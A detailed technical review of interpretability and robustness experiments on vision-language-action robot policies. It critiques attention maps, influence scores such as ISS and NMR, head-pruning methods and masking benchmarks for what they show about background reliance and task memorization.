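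Hiding a control token helps to show that an effect is specific to the input being tested. Shi and colleagues found that hiding a newline token from OpenVLA's action tokens lowered the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, while hiding the prompt lowered it by 70.5. They cautiously interpret their results as showing what is "necessary under this defined intervention".

Two of their results for π0.5 show why that caution is needed. Blocking only the instruction tokens during action generation barely lowered success, but in another set of results, blocking text during generation lowered it by an average of about 14 points. The second block may have included the start token, a strong attention sink in π0.5. The effect of blocking "text" can therefore depend on exactly which tokens are blocked.

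On LIBERO-10, success fell from 93.5% to 0% when Shi and colleagues stopped image and text tokens from exchanging information, but rose to 71.5% when they also hid the text from the action tokens. One possible explanation is that text tokens processed without the image misled the policy until they were hidden. So a drop to zero after blocking one exchange of information doesn't prove that the policy needed that information. On another suite, also hiding the text lowered success from 71.5% to 46%, so the effects of the two interventions can't simply be added.

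Activation replacement is a more targeted method. Suppose two scenes are identical except that the cup is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The researcher runs the policy on both, then repeats the run on the left scene with the wall tokens' internal vectors copied from the right scene. The effect is

share transferred = (grasp after copying − left grasp) / (right grasp − left grasp)

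A share of 0 means the copied vectors made no difference, and 1 means the robot now reaches for the cup's position in the other scene. A high share would show the wall tokens carry information about the cup, even though the wall looks the same in both images. Covering the wall's pixels couldn't reveal this, because the encoder might store the same information in another patch's token.

Copying has limits too. It gives the policy cup tokens from one scene and wall tokens from another, a combination that might not come from any real image. And if several tokens hold the cup's position, copying only one of them may change nothing, as with the two cameras.

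### Scoring attention heads with CIGMA

*CIGMA*, which Maliha and Hougen presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, combines image edits with changes inside the model to find attention heads that make an image classifier depend on the background. For each photograph, the method first searches for a small, smooth mask that preserves the model's prediction when everything outside the mask is replaced with the image's average colour. It treats 35% of the pixels as foreground and the rest as background.

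It then removes each part in turn and measures the change in the predicted class probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS):

foreground gain = JS(original prediction, prediction without foreground)

background gain = JS(original prediction, prediction without background)

background influence ratio = background gain / (foreground gain + background gain)

A ratio above 0.5 means that removing the background changes the prediction more than removing the foreground does. With the default settings, the average gains after CIGMA edited the models were 0.285 for the foreground and 0.021 for the background, which gives a ratio of about 0.07.

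To score a head, CIGMA sets the head's weights to zero and recomputes the background gain. The score is the average fall in background gain, and the method permanently removes the 16 highest-scoring heads. On three small-image benchmarks and three vision-language models, *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and reductions in background reliance of 79.5% to 88.1%. The ranking of heads was stable across different subsets of images, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Replacing the average-colour fill with blur raised the ratio only from 0.069 to 0.075.

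However, CIGMA's definition of foreground is a weakness. The method chooses the foreground mask so that removing everything outside it changes the prediction as little as possible, and then calls that change the background gain. If a classifier recognized ducks by the water around them, the mask could include the water, and the background gain would be low. So a low ratio doesn't prove that the model relies on the object. Better evidence comes from Waterbirds, a test set in which some birds appear against an atypical background. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 68.9% to 86.2% after the heads were removed from the model.

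The head score can also mislead, because removing a head could make the model insensitive to the whole image, which would lower the background gain and give the head a high score. Checking the foreground gain as well would catch this. Removing only the selected heads in the early, middle or late layers lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains from removing all 16 unless the groups have a very different effect together than separately.

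CIGMA works on classifiers, but a version for robot policies could replace the divergence between class probabilities with the distance between actions, averaged over random seeds. In simulation, it could take the foreground mask from the simulator instead of the policy's own output, which would avoid the problem with the ducks. Its scores would show which heads pass on the effect of a background edit. Researchers would still have to run the robot in closed loop, with and without background changes, to find out whether removing those heads helps.

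## Do influence scores reveal background reliance and predict failure?

Covering a poster shows whether a policy depends on the poster. Measuring its reliance on the whole background requires a score for every part of the image and a way to combine the scores. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes both. (FocusVLA, whose first author is also called Zhang, is by a different team.) The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) estimates how strongly each part of the camera image influences the action. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential area that lies in the background.

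The lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability* reports that robots relying more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments, and it presents the method as a way to tell before deployment when a policy is likely to fail. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they cover one policy, π0.5, on 41 simulated tasks.

### From random masks to an influence map

The score adapts a method for image classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). To make each mask, RISE draws a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is visible with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. It darkens the hidden parts of the image and records the classifier's probability for the class of interest. After 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the classifier, a pixel's importance is the average probability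 over the masks that left it visible. In one photograph of sheep, a classifier also reported a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

Zhang and colleagues blur the hidden parts instead of darkening them, and they measure the change in action instead of a class probability. For a camera image V and a random mask mₖ, with 1 where the image stays sharp and 0 where it becomes blurred, they compute

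V′ₖ = V ⊙ mₖ + V_blur ⊙ (1 − mₖ)

δₖ = ‖π(V′ₖ) − π(V)‖²

S = [1 / (N(1 − p))] · Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖ)

Here p is the probability that a cell stays sharp and N is the number of masks. The factor (1 − mₖ) assigns each change in action to the parts that mask k blurred. With their settings of p = 0.3 and N = 100, about 70 masks blur any given cell, so S is roughly the average squared change in action over those 70 masks. To save time, they score only some frames in a recording and interpolate the maps for the rest.

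The squared change stands in for a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after blurring. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction and means μ₁ and μ₂, then

KL divergence = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²)

and the two measures rank regions identically. But π0.5 generates its actions by flow matching, which can produce distributions with several separate peaks, so the Gaussian formula is an approximation at best.

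The theory and the algorithm also differ in what they compare. The formal definition replaces one token with an average token, while the algorithm blurs many parts of the image at once. The derivation measures error against the demonstrator's action, while the algorithm measures it against the policy's own action on the sharp image. The policy's own action is the better reference for finding influence, because blurring the wall might move the policy closer to the demonstrator's action. Its error against the demonstrator would then fall, even though the change shows that the wall influences the policy.

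Blurring pixels gives the influence score an advantage over attention maps. The blur happens before the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the score measures the effect of the part of the image that supplied the information.

### Two patches, only one of which matters

An example with a two-patch image illustrates a property of the score that affects several of the paper's results. Suppose blurring patch 1 always causes an error of 1 and blurring patch 2 has no effect. Each patch independently stays sharp with probability 0.3.

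Whenever a mask blurs patch 1, the error is 1, so patch 1 gets a score of 1. Patch 2 should get 0, but 70% of the masks that blur patch 2 also blur patch 1, so those errors count toward patch 2's score.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.7 |
| Score minus the mean error of 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The general rule is

score of a patch = mean error + p × (mean error with the patch blurred − mean error with it sharp)

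The difference in brackets is the patch's actual effect. The score multiplies this effect by 0.3 and adds the same constant for every patch. Subtracting the mean error removes the constant, and dividing by 0.3 then gives the true effects of 1 and 0. RISE has the same property. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into a common framework, describes RISE's score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included, rather than the difference between including and excluding it.

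Zhang and colleagues recognize that their score isn't a difference. They argue, correctly, that subtracting a constant would leave the ranking of the patches unchanged. But it would change any result that uses the scores' sizes, such as a patch's share of the total or the similarity between two maps.

Random masks can also detect redundant views. In the earlier case, a cup is visible in both the head camera and the wrist camera, and the error is 1 only when both views are blurred. If the masks for the two cameras are independent, each view of the cup scores 0.7, while an irrelevant patch scores slightly less, at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

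Small gaps are a problem because the scores also vary by chance. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that blur a cell, 70, rather than the actual number, which has a standard deviation of about 4.6. A cell blurred in 75 masks therefore gets a score about 7% too high. If blurring a cell raises the error by 10% of the mean, the rule above implies that its score rises by only 3% of the mean, less than half the typical deviation from uneven mask counts alone. With 4,000 masks, half of which leave any given pixel visible, the same deviation in RISE is only 1.6%. Petsiuk and colleagues still found background noise in some of their maps, which they attribute partly to sampling.

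Dividing by the actual number of masks that hide a cell would remove this source of noise. Zhang and colleagues don't do this because the estimate becomes unstable when that number is small. But with 100 masks and a 70% chance of blurring, that almost never happens.

The policy's random starting noise also affects the scores. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which compares the actions of slightly altered copies of a policy, uses the same noise for every copy. Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing this. Without it, random variation in the policy's actions adds to every δₖ, which raises the constant and makes the maps noisier.

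### How much of the image do the masks blur?

The paper defines p inconsistently. In the algorithm, p is the "keep probability", which agrees with the derivation, so p = 0.3 means that about 70% of the image is blurred. But in the experiment used to choose the value, p is a "mask ratio", which would mean that only 30% is blurred. Patch 2 in the two-patch example would then score 0.3 instead of 0.7. The definition of p also affects how unfamiliar the masked images are to the policy, and therefore how much of the change in action comes from the blur itself.

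That experiment compared five values of p and four values of N on 500 recorded episodes per setting, and selected the setting with the smallest average change in action. According to the project page of *Embodied Interpretability*, the chosen setting shows that the interventions don't disrupt the policy's ability to generate correct actions. Staying close to familiar images is a reasonable aim, but this criterion favours masks that have little effect, and a mask that hid nothing would score best.

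The measured errors don't show which meaning of p is right. More blurring should generally cause more error, but with 100 masks, the average error was 4.4, 3.9, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4 thousandths as p rose from 0.1 to 0.5. At p = 0.3, the error was 5.5 thousandths with 50 masks, 3.7 with 100, 4.1 with 150 and 5.3 with 200. More masks of the same kind should make the average more precise but shouldn't move it up and down like this.

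### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To turn an influence map into a single number, Zhang and colleagues divide every image into three regions with masks from the simulator. One contains the robot arm and gripper. The second, the support region, contains the objects in the task and structures such as the table. Everything else is nuisance, including walls, reflections and distractor objects. If H is the set of the top k% of the influence map and B is the nuisance region, then

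NMR@k = |H ∩ B| / |H|

averaged over frames. They use k = 10 by default. If 26 of an image's 256 patches make up the top tenth and 5 of these are on the wall, the ratio is 5/26, or 0.19.

They argue that a good policy should have a ratio near 0, because the robot and the support region contain everything an ideal expert needs to choose the action. They call any dependence on the rest a "causal hallucination". This is too strong, because a fixed background can be a useful cue to the camera's position. The division also misses some reliance they would want to catch. Their opening figure lists shadows among the irrelevant cues in failed trials, but a shadow on the table falls inside the table's mask, so it would probably count as support.

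An appendix gives a different formula:

ρ = (sum of the scores in the nuisance region) / (sum of all scores)

This is a share of the total score, whereas the first formula counts places. The constant from the two-patch example barely affects the count but can dominate the share. Suppose only one cell in a 7 by 7 grid, on the gripper, affects the action. That cell scores 1 and the other 48 score 0.7. If 24 of those 48 show wall, the wall's share of the total is 16.8/34.6, or 49%, even though the policy doesn't depend on the wall. After subtracting the mean error, the share is 0.

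The count also has a weakness, because it always selects a tenth of the image, however little of the image matters. In the same grid, the top tenth is about five cells. One is the gripper, and the other four are chosen at random from 48 equally unimportant cells. On average, two of those four will be wall, which gives a ratio of 0.4. In practice, the ratio would probably be lower, because the smooth enlargement of the masks also makes the gripper's neighbours look important. But noise still pushes the ratio towards the background's share of the area, which differs between tasks and cameras.

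In the extreme case, if a policy ignored its cameras altogether, all its scores would come from noise, and its ratio would reflect only how much of the image was background. Reporting the image's total influence next to the ratio would prevent readers from mistaking such a ratio for reliance on the background.

Zhang and colleagues report the ratio after four different edits to one frame of a jar-closing task.

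| Edit | Front camera | Overhead camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Added texture | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Warping | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Blurred blocks | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

They take the low values for the wrist camera as a sign that the policy concentrates on the gripper and the jar. That may be right, but a wrist camera close to the jar also tends to see less background. In the front view, the ratio more than doubles between added texture and warping at the same moment of the same task, so a ratio from a single frame is not a stable property of the policy. In a demonstration on the project page, the ratio averages 0.17 over a whole episode and all three cameras.

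### The correlation with success

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks in RLBench, a robot simulator. They tested it on those tasks and on 23 new ones, 13 of which had objects or movements similar to those in the training tasks. They ran every task 25 times with each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones.

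They then plotted the nuisance ratio against the success rate, with one point for each task and seed. The correlation was −0.77, so tasks with more influence in the background tended to have lower success rates. This was the strongest correlation among the five values of k they tested between 1 and 20, but they describe the correlation as only slightly weaker at the smallest and largest k, so picking the best can't have changed the result much.

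Plotting familiar and new tasks together can create a correlation even if none exists within either group. The policy does worse on new tasks for many reasons, and if its ratio is also higher there, the ratio and failure will appear linked. Given the published success rates, a ratio that only separated familiar tasks from new ones could have a correlation with success no stronger than about −0.49. To reach −0.77, the ratio must also correlate with success within the groups, at about −0.68 or stronger after each group's average is removed.

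The pooling therefore doesn't explain away the result, but Zhang and colleagues give only one coefficient for all tasks together. About two thirds of the variation in success within the groups comes from the training tasks, where success ranged from 0% for placing cups on a holder to 100% for pushing buttons. The relation could be much weaker among the new tasks, which are the ones that matter for a claim about generalization.

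The plot also contains less independent evidence than its 205 points suggest, because the five seeds gave nearly the same results. On 13 of the 18 training tasks, the success rate was identical under all five seeds, and on the other five tasks it varied by only one trial in 25. For a task with a true success rate of 28%, the rates measured in independent sets of 25 trials should typically differ from 28% by about 9 percentage points. Yet two tasks had a success rate of exactly 28% under all five seeds, so the seeds probably led to much the same scenes and movements.

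Using the 41 tasks as the sample size is safer than using the 205 results. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation then widens from [−0.82, −0.71] to [−0.87, −0.61], which is still clearly negative.

### What the correlation can predict

All the data points come from one policy, π0.5, which had a higher nuisance ratio on tasks where it often failed. They don't support the lay summary's suggestion that robots with higher ratios fail more often than robots with lower ones. Testing that would require several policies on the same tasks.

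Even for one policy, background reliance may not cause the failures. A policy that hasn't learned a task may respond to changes anywhere in the image. Its influence map would then be diffuse, and its ratio would move towards the background's share of the area. The high ratio would be a symptom of the policy's uncertainty, so painting the wall a neutral colour wouldn't help the robot.

Other research shows that uncertainty scores can also correlate with failure. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers disturbed the policy's starting observations in various ways and to various degrees. Disturbances that were easier to detect with three uncertainty scores tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. However, mild image noise raised some scores without any observed loss of success. These correlations are across disturbances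 rather than tasks, so they can't be compared directly with −0.77. Zhang and colleagues would still need to show that their ratio predicts failure better than such a score before attributing its predictive power to the background.

Some of the failures also have an obvious explanation unrelated to the background, which is that the tasks require precision. π0.5 never managed to put a ring on a peg or a shape into a shape sorter, although it had trained on both tasks. A policy could look only at the ring and the peg and still miss.

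Failure might cause the high ratio. The paper calls its protocol strictly offline, but it also describes computing the scores for each seed alongside the success rates, so the scored frames may have come from the policy's own attempts. A robot that has knocked over the cup spends the rest of the trial in situations unlike its training data, so its influence map may become diffuse. Scoring only the frames before the first mistake would rule this out.

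A direct test would change the background while the robot works. If the ratio measures harmful reliance, this should reduce success most on the tasks with the highest ratios. Zhang and colleagues edited the nuisance regions but measured how the predicted actions and the maps changed, not whether the robot still succeeded. Shi and colleagues replaced the background while π0.5 performed other tasks, but they did not calculate this ratio. Combining the two experiments would show whether a high ratio predicts failure when the background changes.

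### The comparison with attention maps

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their score explains the policy more faithfully than attention does. They compare it with an attention map and a map of token norms, the lengths of the vision encoder's output vectors.

In a stability test, the researchers added random noise to the nuisance regions in the 200 episodes where noise over the whole image had changed the action least. A good map should stay nearly the same if the action does. They compared the maps using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two maps have the same pattern.

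| Map | Similarity before and after noise | Change in action |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Attention | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

They consider ISS the best overall because its map is stable and its change in action is small. But the change in action should depend on the policy and the noise, not on which map someone draws afterwards, so it is odd that the token norm has a different value for it. The token norm has the most stable map.

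The similarity of 0.995 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the constant in the scores makes very different maps look alike. Suppose two maps of the 7 by 7 grid have scores of 0.7 everywhere except for a score of 1 in one cell, which is on the gripper in one map and on the wall in the other. The maps mark entirely different regions as important, yet their cosine similarity is 0.996. It falls to 0 after subtracting the mean error. The actual maps may contain a smaller constant, but the test should use scores without it.

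The faithfulness test used 1,000 episodes in which the nuisance regions were edited by adding texture, warping the image or blurring random blocks. It measured the correlation between the change in each map and the change in the predicted action. ISS had the highest correlations across the three kinds of edit (0.78, 0.64 and 0.72), followed by attention (0.64, 0.49 and 0.56) and token norms (0.47, 0.33 and 0.40).

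ISS has a built-in advantage here because it is calculated from changes in action. Just before a grasp, for example, a policy may be sensitive to almost any change in the image. An edit to the wall then changes both the action and the policy's responses to the 100 blurred versions used to calculate ISS. Far from any object, neither changes much. This shared pattern alone would produce a correlation, even if the map highlighted the wrong places. The blurred-block edit also uses the same kind of random mask as ISS.

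Petsiuk and colleagues used a more direct test, called deletion. They removed pixels from most to least important according to the map and measured how fast the classifier's probability fell. A smaller area under the probability curve means a better map. For one classifier, the area was 0.108 with RISE, 0.123 with Grad-CAM and 0.142 with a sliding grey square. The same test for a robot policy would hide the regions with the highest scores and check whether the action changes more than when equally large regions with low scores are hidden. Using a fill other than blur would avoid testing the scores with the same method that produced them.

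The attention map in the comparison is also unusual. Zhang and colleagues took it from the last layer of SigLIP, π0.5's vision encoder, and added up the attention each patch receives from all the others. The encoder never receives the instruction, so its attention can't depend on the instruction, although they say this layer captures features aligned with it. Most maps in the debate about robot policies show attention from action or instruction tokens, which this experiment didn't test. SigLIP is also the source of the oversized position embeddings that Larchenko and colleagues found.

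The correlations suggest that ISS follows the action better than the encoder's attention does. They don't show how ISS compares with attention from the action tokens, attention rollout, or attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors.

Zhang and colleagues support their case with example maps from the jar task, in which ISS highlights the arm, the gripper's fingers and the lid, while attention and token norms are scattered over the background. These examples alone are weak evidence that ISS maps are faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues warned against judging maps by how well they match the object a person would point to, because a classifier might recognize a car by the road under it, and a faithful map would then have to show the road. Similarly, if a policy relied on the wall, a faithful map would have to highlight the wall.

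### Cost and stated limits

With 100 masks, scoring one moment takes 5.18 seconds, while a single run of the policy takes 0.079 seconds. Scoring time is proportional to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.35 seconds for 200. In the experiments, π0.5 made a new plan every 0.4 seconds, so scoring with 100 masks is about 13 times too slow to keep up with the robot. Zhang and colleagues recommend the score for analysing recordings and for safety checks before deployment.

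They point out that covering each patch separately would take far more computation, since three cameras with 256 patches each would require 768 runs. But their masks use a coarser grid of 49 cells, and covering each cell separately in each of the three images would take 147 runs, or about 7.6 seconds at the same speed. This would take less than 50% longer than the random masks and would measure each cell's effect directly, without the constant, but it would miss the redundant views that random masks can find.

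The paper lists three main limitations. The score assumes that the policy has one dominant way to act. If it has two, blurring the image might switch the policy from one to the other, causing a large squared change that doesn't show which region guided either choice. The score is also too slow to compute while the robot is working. Finally, the ratio depends on accurate background masks. With a real robot, a segmentation model has to produce these masks, and any errors in them carry over into the ratio.

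Zhang and colleagues plan to test other policies and benchmarks, develop versions of the score for policies with several options, and look for ways to identify nuisance regions from the policy's responses instead of from masks. They caution that attribution scores "are approximate and do not certify the correctness of a model's reasoning".

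## What do robot policies turn out to depend on?

Experiments that edit a policy's input usually show that the policy depends strongly on the view around the gripper and on where objects stood during training. The target object's appearance often matters less, and the instruction matters mainly when the scene allows several tasks. Few of these studies also recorded attention, so heatmaps can rarely be checked directly against their results.

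### Covering the gripper and the target

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark built on the 40 simulated tasks of LIBERO, edits the camera images while a policy is running. It tested three VLAs and three world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will develop. Separate edits masked the target object, the receptacle it belongs in, or an "interaction cue", which could be the gripper, the area where the gripper touches the object, or the area where the object touches its destination. Each model attempted each task ten times under every edit.

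| Model | No mask | Target object masked | Receptacle masked | Interaction cues masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 91.3% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 47.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 69.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 84.7% | 96.8% | 70.4% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 69.1% |

Masking the gripper hurt performance most in all six models. Masking the target object hurt it much less, probably because LIBERO puts objects in nearly the same places in training and testing. A policy can then reach for the usual place without finding the object in the image. The benchmark's team therefore doesn't treat a high score with a masked target as evidence of robustness.

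These results differ sharply from those of Shi and colleagues, who painted over the target in the background colour and saw success fall by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 4 and 6 points in *LIBERO-VPro*. Some of the gap comes from averaging, since the *LIBERO-VPro* masks covered between a quarter and all of the object, and some were present for only part of the task. The two edits may also remove different information, because a visible patch over a bottle still marks its location, while background paint hides that too. Another *LIBERO-VPro* result fits this explanation. When the two camera views conflicted over whether an object was present, π0.5 succeeded in only 57% of trials, even though one view was still accurate.

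The two studies also differ on how much the policy depends on seeing the robot. Painting out the whole robot lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 18 points in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, while masking the interaction cues in the benchmark lowered it by 81. A mask over the gripper may also hide whatever is between its fingers, and in the wrist camera it could hide much of the image. The benchmark has no control mask of the same size over an unimportant region, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from hiding the gripper itself.

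The team briefly replaced whole images with black or noise at different stages of a task. This had little effect during the grasp and more while the arm was reaching for the object, carrying it or about to put it down. The policies may therefore use the view of the gripper more to steer the arm than to check the grip.

Five of the six models also depended more on the wrist camera than on the external one. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials with only the wrist image and in 2% with only the external image. LaWAM was the exception, at 1% and 35% respectively. Removing a view could cause failures just because the input is unlike anything in training, but the team also tested outdated images, which look normal. Delaying, freezing or replaying the wrist images lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 11%, while doing the same to the external images lowered it to 37%. A heatmap over only the external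 image would therefore omit the camera that most of these models depend on more.

### The robot's outline and its colours

A policy can need information about where the robot is but not about what it looks like. In *SHADOW*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) studied this while looking for a way to train a policy on one robot arm and run it on another. They replaced the arm in each camera image with a flat black silhouette, computed from the joint angles and a 3D model of the arm. As a preliminary check on a single arm, they trained and tested some policies with ordinary images and others with silhouettes.

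Success rates showed no general decline when silhouettes replaced ordinary images. In simulation, with 100 runs per task, success rose from 97% to 99% for a simple stacking task, stayed at 86% for stacking three objects, and fell from 95% to 93% for inserting a coffee pod. On a real arm, it stayed at 92% for stacking cups and rose from 70% to 76% for stacking blocks. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the real tests had only 25 runs per task, so a success rate of 92% would have had to fall to about 68% for the loss to be significant.

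These tasks can therefore be learned without the colours and surface of the arm. Lepert and colleagues trained a new policy for the silhouettes, so their result doesn't show whether a policy trained on ordinary images ignores these details. Editing the images at test time would show whether an existing policy depends on them.

The outline, by contrast, mattered a great deal. A policy trained with the silhouette of a Panda arm succeeded at the simple stacking task in 94% of trials with that arm, but in only 2% and 0% with the silhouettes of two other arms. When every training and test image contained the outlines of both the old and the new arm, success on the new arms rose to 97%. The policy trained on one outline had therefore come to depend on the arm's exact shape, which is irrelevant to stacking blocks. The policy was a convolutional network, so it has no attention map to compare with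 this result.

### Objects in unfamiliar places

*LIBERO-VPro* also tests whether a policy finds the target by its appearance or its usual position. The team added a second object that resembled the target, blocked the arm's usual path, or stood in the target's usual place.

| Added object | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Same category as the target | 80% | 88% |
| Same colour | 93% | 93% |
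| Same shape | 89% | 92% |
| Same use | 93% | 94% |
| In the arm's usual path | 32% | 36% |
| In the target's usual place | 4% | 22% |

A policy that located the target by its appearance should have had the most trouble with lookalikes. Putting another object in the target's usual place means moving the target, so part of the drop could come from the difficulty of reaching a new position. But in these trials the gripper also touched only the wrong object much more often, as expected if it was heading for the usual place.

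The same edit had a similar effect on a real robot arm, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 fell from ten successes to one in a pick-and-place task and from ten to none in a simpler task of moving an object. LaWAM fell from eight to none in both tasks.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different team from that of *Gaze Prompts*) had already argued that high scores on LIBERO mostly reflect memorized movements. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks with barely visible changes in object position. When they shifted the object by more than 0.2 simulator units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0.5's did the same beyond about 0.4. On LIBERO-Goal, one of the four task suites, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time with changed positions, while the other two models scored 0%.

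Zhou and colleagues also describe a task in which the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed the gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. No response would have been correct with the bottle gone, but the empty grasp shows that the robot can go through the movement without the object. The paper gives only examples of these cases, with no success counts, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs. On LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark from 2025, small changes to the scene also caused large drops in success.

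Some changes to a task harm performance more than others. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded about 85% of the time on average when the target was tapered, twisted or otherwise deformed. Its success fell to 65% when the receptacle was switched between open and closed in a way that required different actions, such as opening a closed drawer first, and to 30% when the object started in a different pose. When the physical state stayed the same but the image made it ambiguous, success was 97% and 84%. The models thus coped better with ambiguous images of a familiar situation than with situations that required a different movement, even when the image was clear.

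### Copying one task's activity into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) look for the cause of these failures inside the policy. They propose that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the workspace rather than to the objects there.

In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's internal values while it did task A, then wrote them into the same policy while it faced the scene and instruction of task B. In π0.5, they overwrote the vectors of all 50 action tokens in two layers at every step. Excluding near-ties, the resulting movement resembled task A's more than task B's in 99.6% of cases. The policy completed task B in only 2.6% of trials. The movement resembled task A's more in 96.4% of cases for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Random values of the same size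 did not produce task A's movement.

The result for π0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two overwritten layers are the last of the 18 that generate its actions. The new scene has little chance to affect the movement after those layers, so overwriting them is close to overwriting the action itself. Even a policy that normally followed objects perfectly would repeat task A's movement under this edit.

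Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity while it controlled a real robot arm during a task, then moved the object 10 to 15 cm. When they copied the recorded activity back into the policy, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on empty air. Without the copied activity, the arm went to the new position, so the policy normally used the current image to locate the object. The contrast with the LIBERO results may come from how much object positions varied in the demonstrations. Experiments that moved objects are therefore better evidence than experiments that copied internal values for the claim that some policies rely on remembered positions.

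### When the instruction matters

A policy that can infer the task from the scene may hardly need the instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the instruction with an empty string. The table shows success with the correct instruction and with no instruction.

| Task suite | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 91% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 60% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 91% → 55% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 48% |
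| LIBERO-Goal | 93% → 6% | 98% → 12% | 94% → 10% |

Without an instruction, all three models did worst on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. GR00T N1.5 fell to 0% there but still reached 70% on LIBERO-Object. The effect also varied by model. On LIBERO-Object, SmolVLA fell from 89% to 0%, while OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed. The π0.5 figures come from 500 trials per suite, but each task always began with the same arrangement of objects, so the trials cover fewer distinct situations than their number suggests.

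These results replace a much stronger claim. In an earlier abstract based on three models, Grant and colleagues reported that policies did as well without an instruction as with one, and that the models' language input was "read but not used". Their tests found no significant difference between empty and correct instructions, which is weak evidence that no difference exists. The larger study found drops of up to 97 points.

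Both versions report that a simple classifier can identify which kind of instruction a model received from its internal values, with over 99% accuracy. The information is therefore present, but it may have no effect on the policy's movements. Even where the instruction has an effect, the policy may not follow its meaning. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

Grant and colleagues' evidence that visual context dominates language is also inconclusive. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of trials without an instruction, but in 80% when they copied in the activity of its vision-language model from a successful run. The policy had received the correct instruction during that run, and its image and instruction tokens exchange information, so the copied activity could have contained the missing instruction.

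Zhou and colleagues report that the robot still picked up the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters. They describe the policies as largely insensitive to the meaning of language, but also write that even slight rewording can cause severe failures. Both can be true if a policy uses the instruction to select a memorized task rather than to identify an object. Rewording could then lead to the wrong movement, while the robot would still succeed with a nonsense instruction if the scene were enough to select the right movement.

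### A driving model that attends to the sky

In *Discrete-WAM*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a policy needs a background region that is bright on its attention map. Their model, developed at the carmaker Xiaomi, plans a car's path over the next few seconds by predicting 40 future accelerations, each with its own action token. They averaged the attention from these tokens to the camera images over all 18 layers and 16 heads. The maps highlighted roads, lane markings, vehicles and traffic signs, but also the sky, especially in the front camera. The sky was bright in early, middle and late layers.

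The researchers suspected that the sky patches served as attention sinks, stored information about the whole scene, or did both. To test whether the car's planning depended on them, they measured how far the planned path and accelerations were from the correct ones when the model received the full front image, the image with its upper third masked, or only the upper third, which usually contains the sky.

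| Front image | Path error | Error in forward acceleration | Error in sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.770 m | 0.475 m/s² | 0.914 m/s² |
| Upper third masked | 0.772 m | 0.476 m/s² | 0.916 m/s² |
| Only upper third kept | 0.780 m | 0.477 m/s² | 0.918 m/s² |

Masking the upper third of the camera image increased the path error by 2 mm, or 0.3%. The model attended to the sky, but by this measure its predictions barely depended on what the camera showed there. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against treating the sky's brightness in the attention map as evidence that the sky strongly influences the driving.

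They also call the lower part of the image "essential" for accurate planning, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. Removing it took away most of the road, the lane markings and the nearby cars, but increased the path error by only 1 cm, or 1.3%. The experiment therefore gives almost as little evidence that planning depends on the road as that it depends on the sky.

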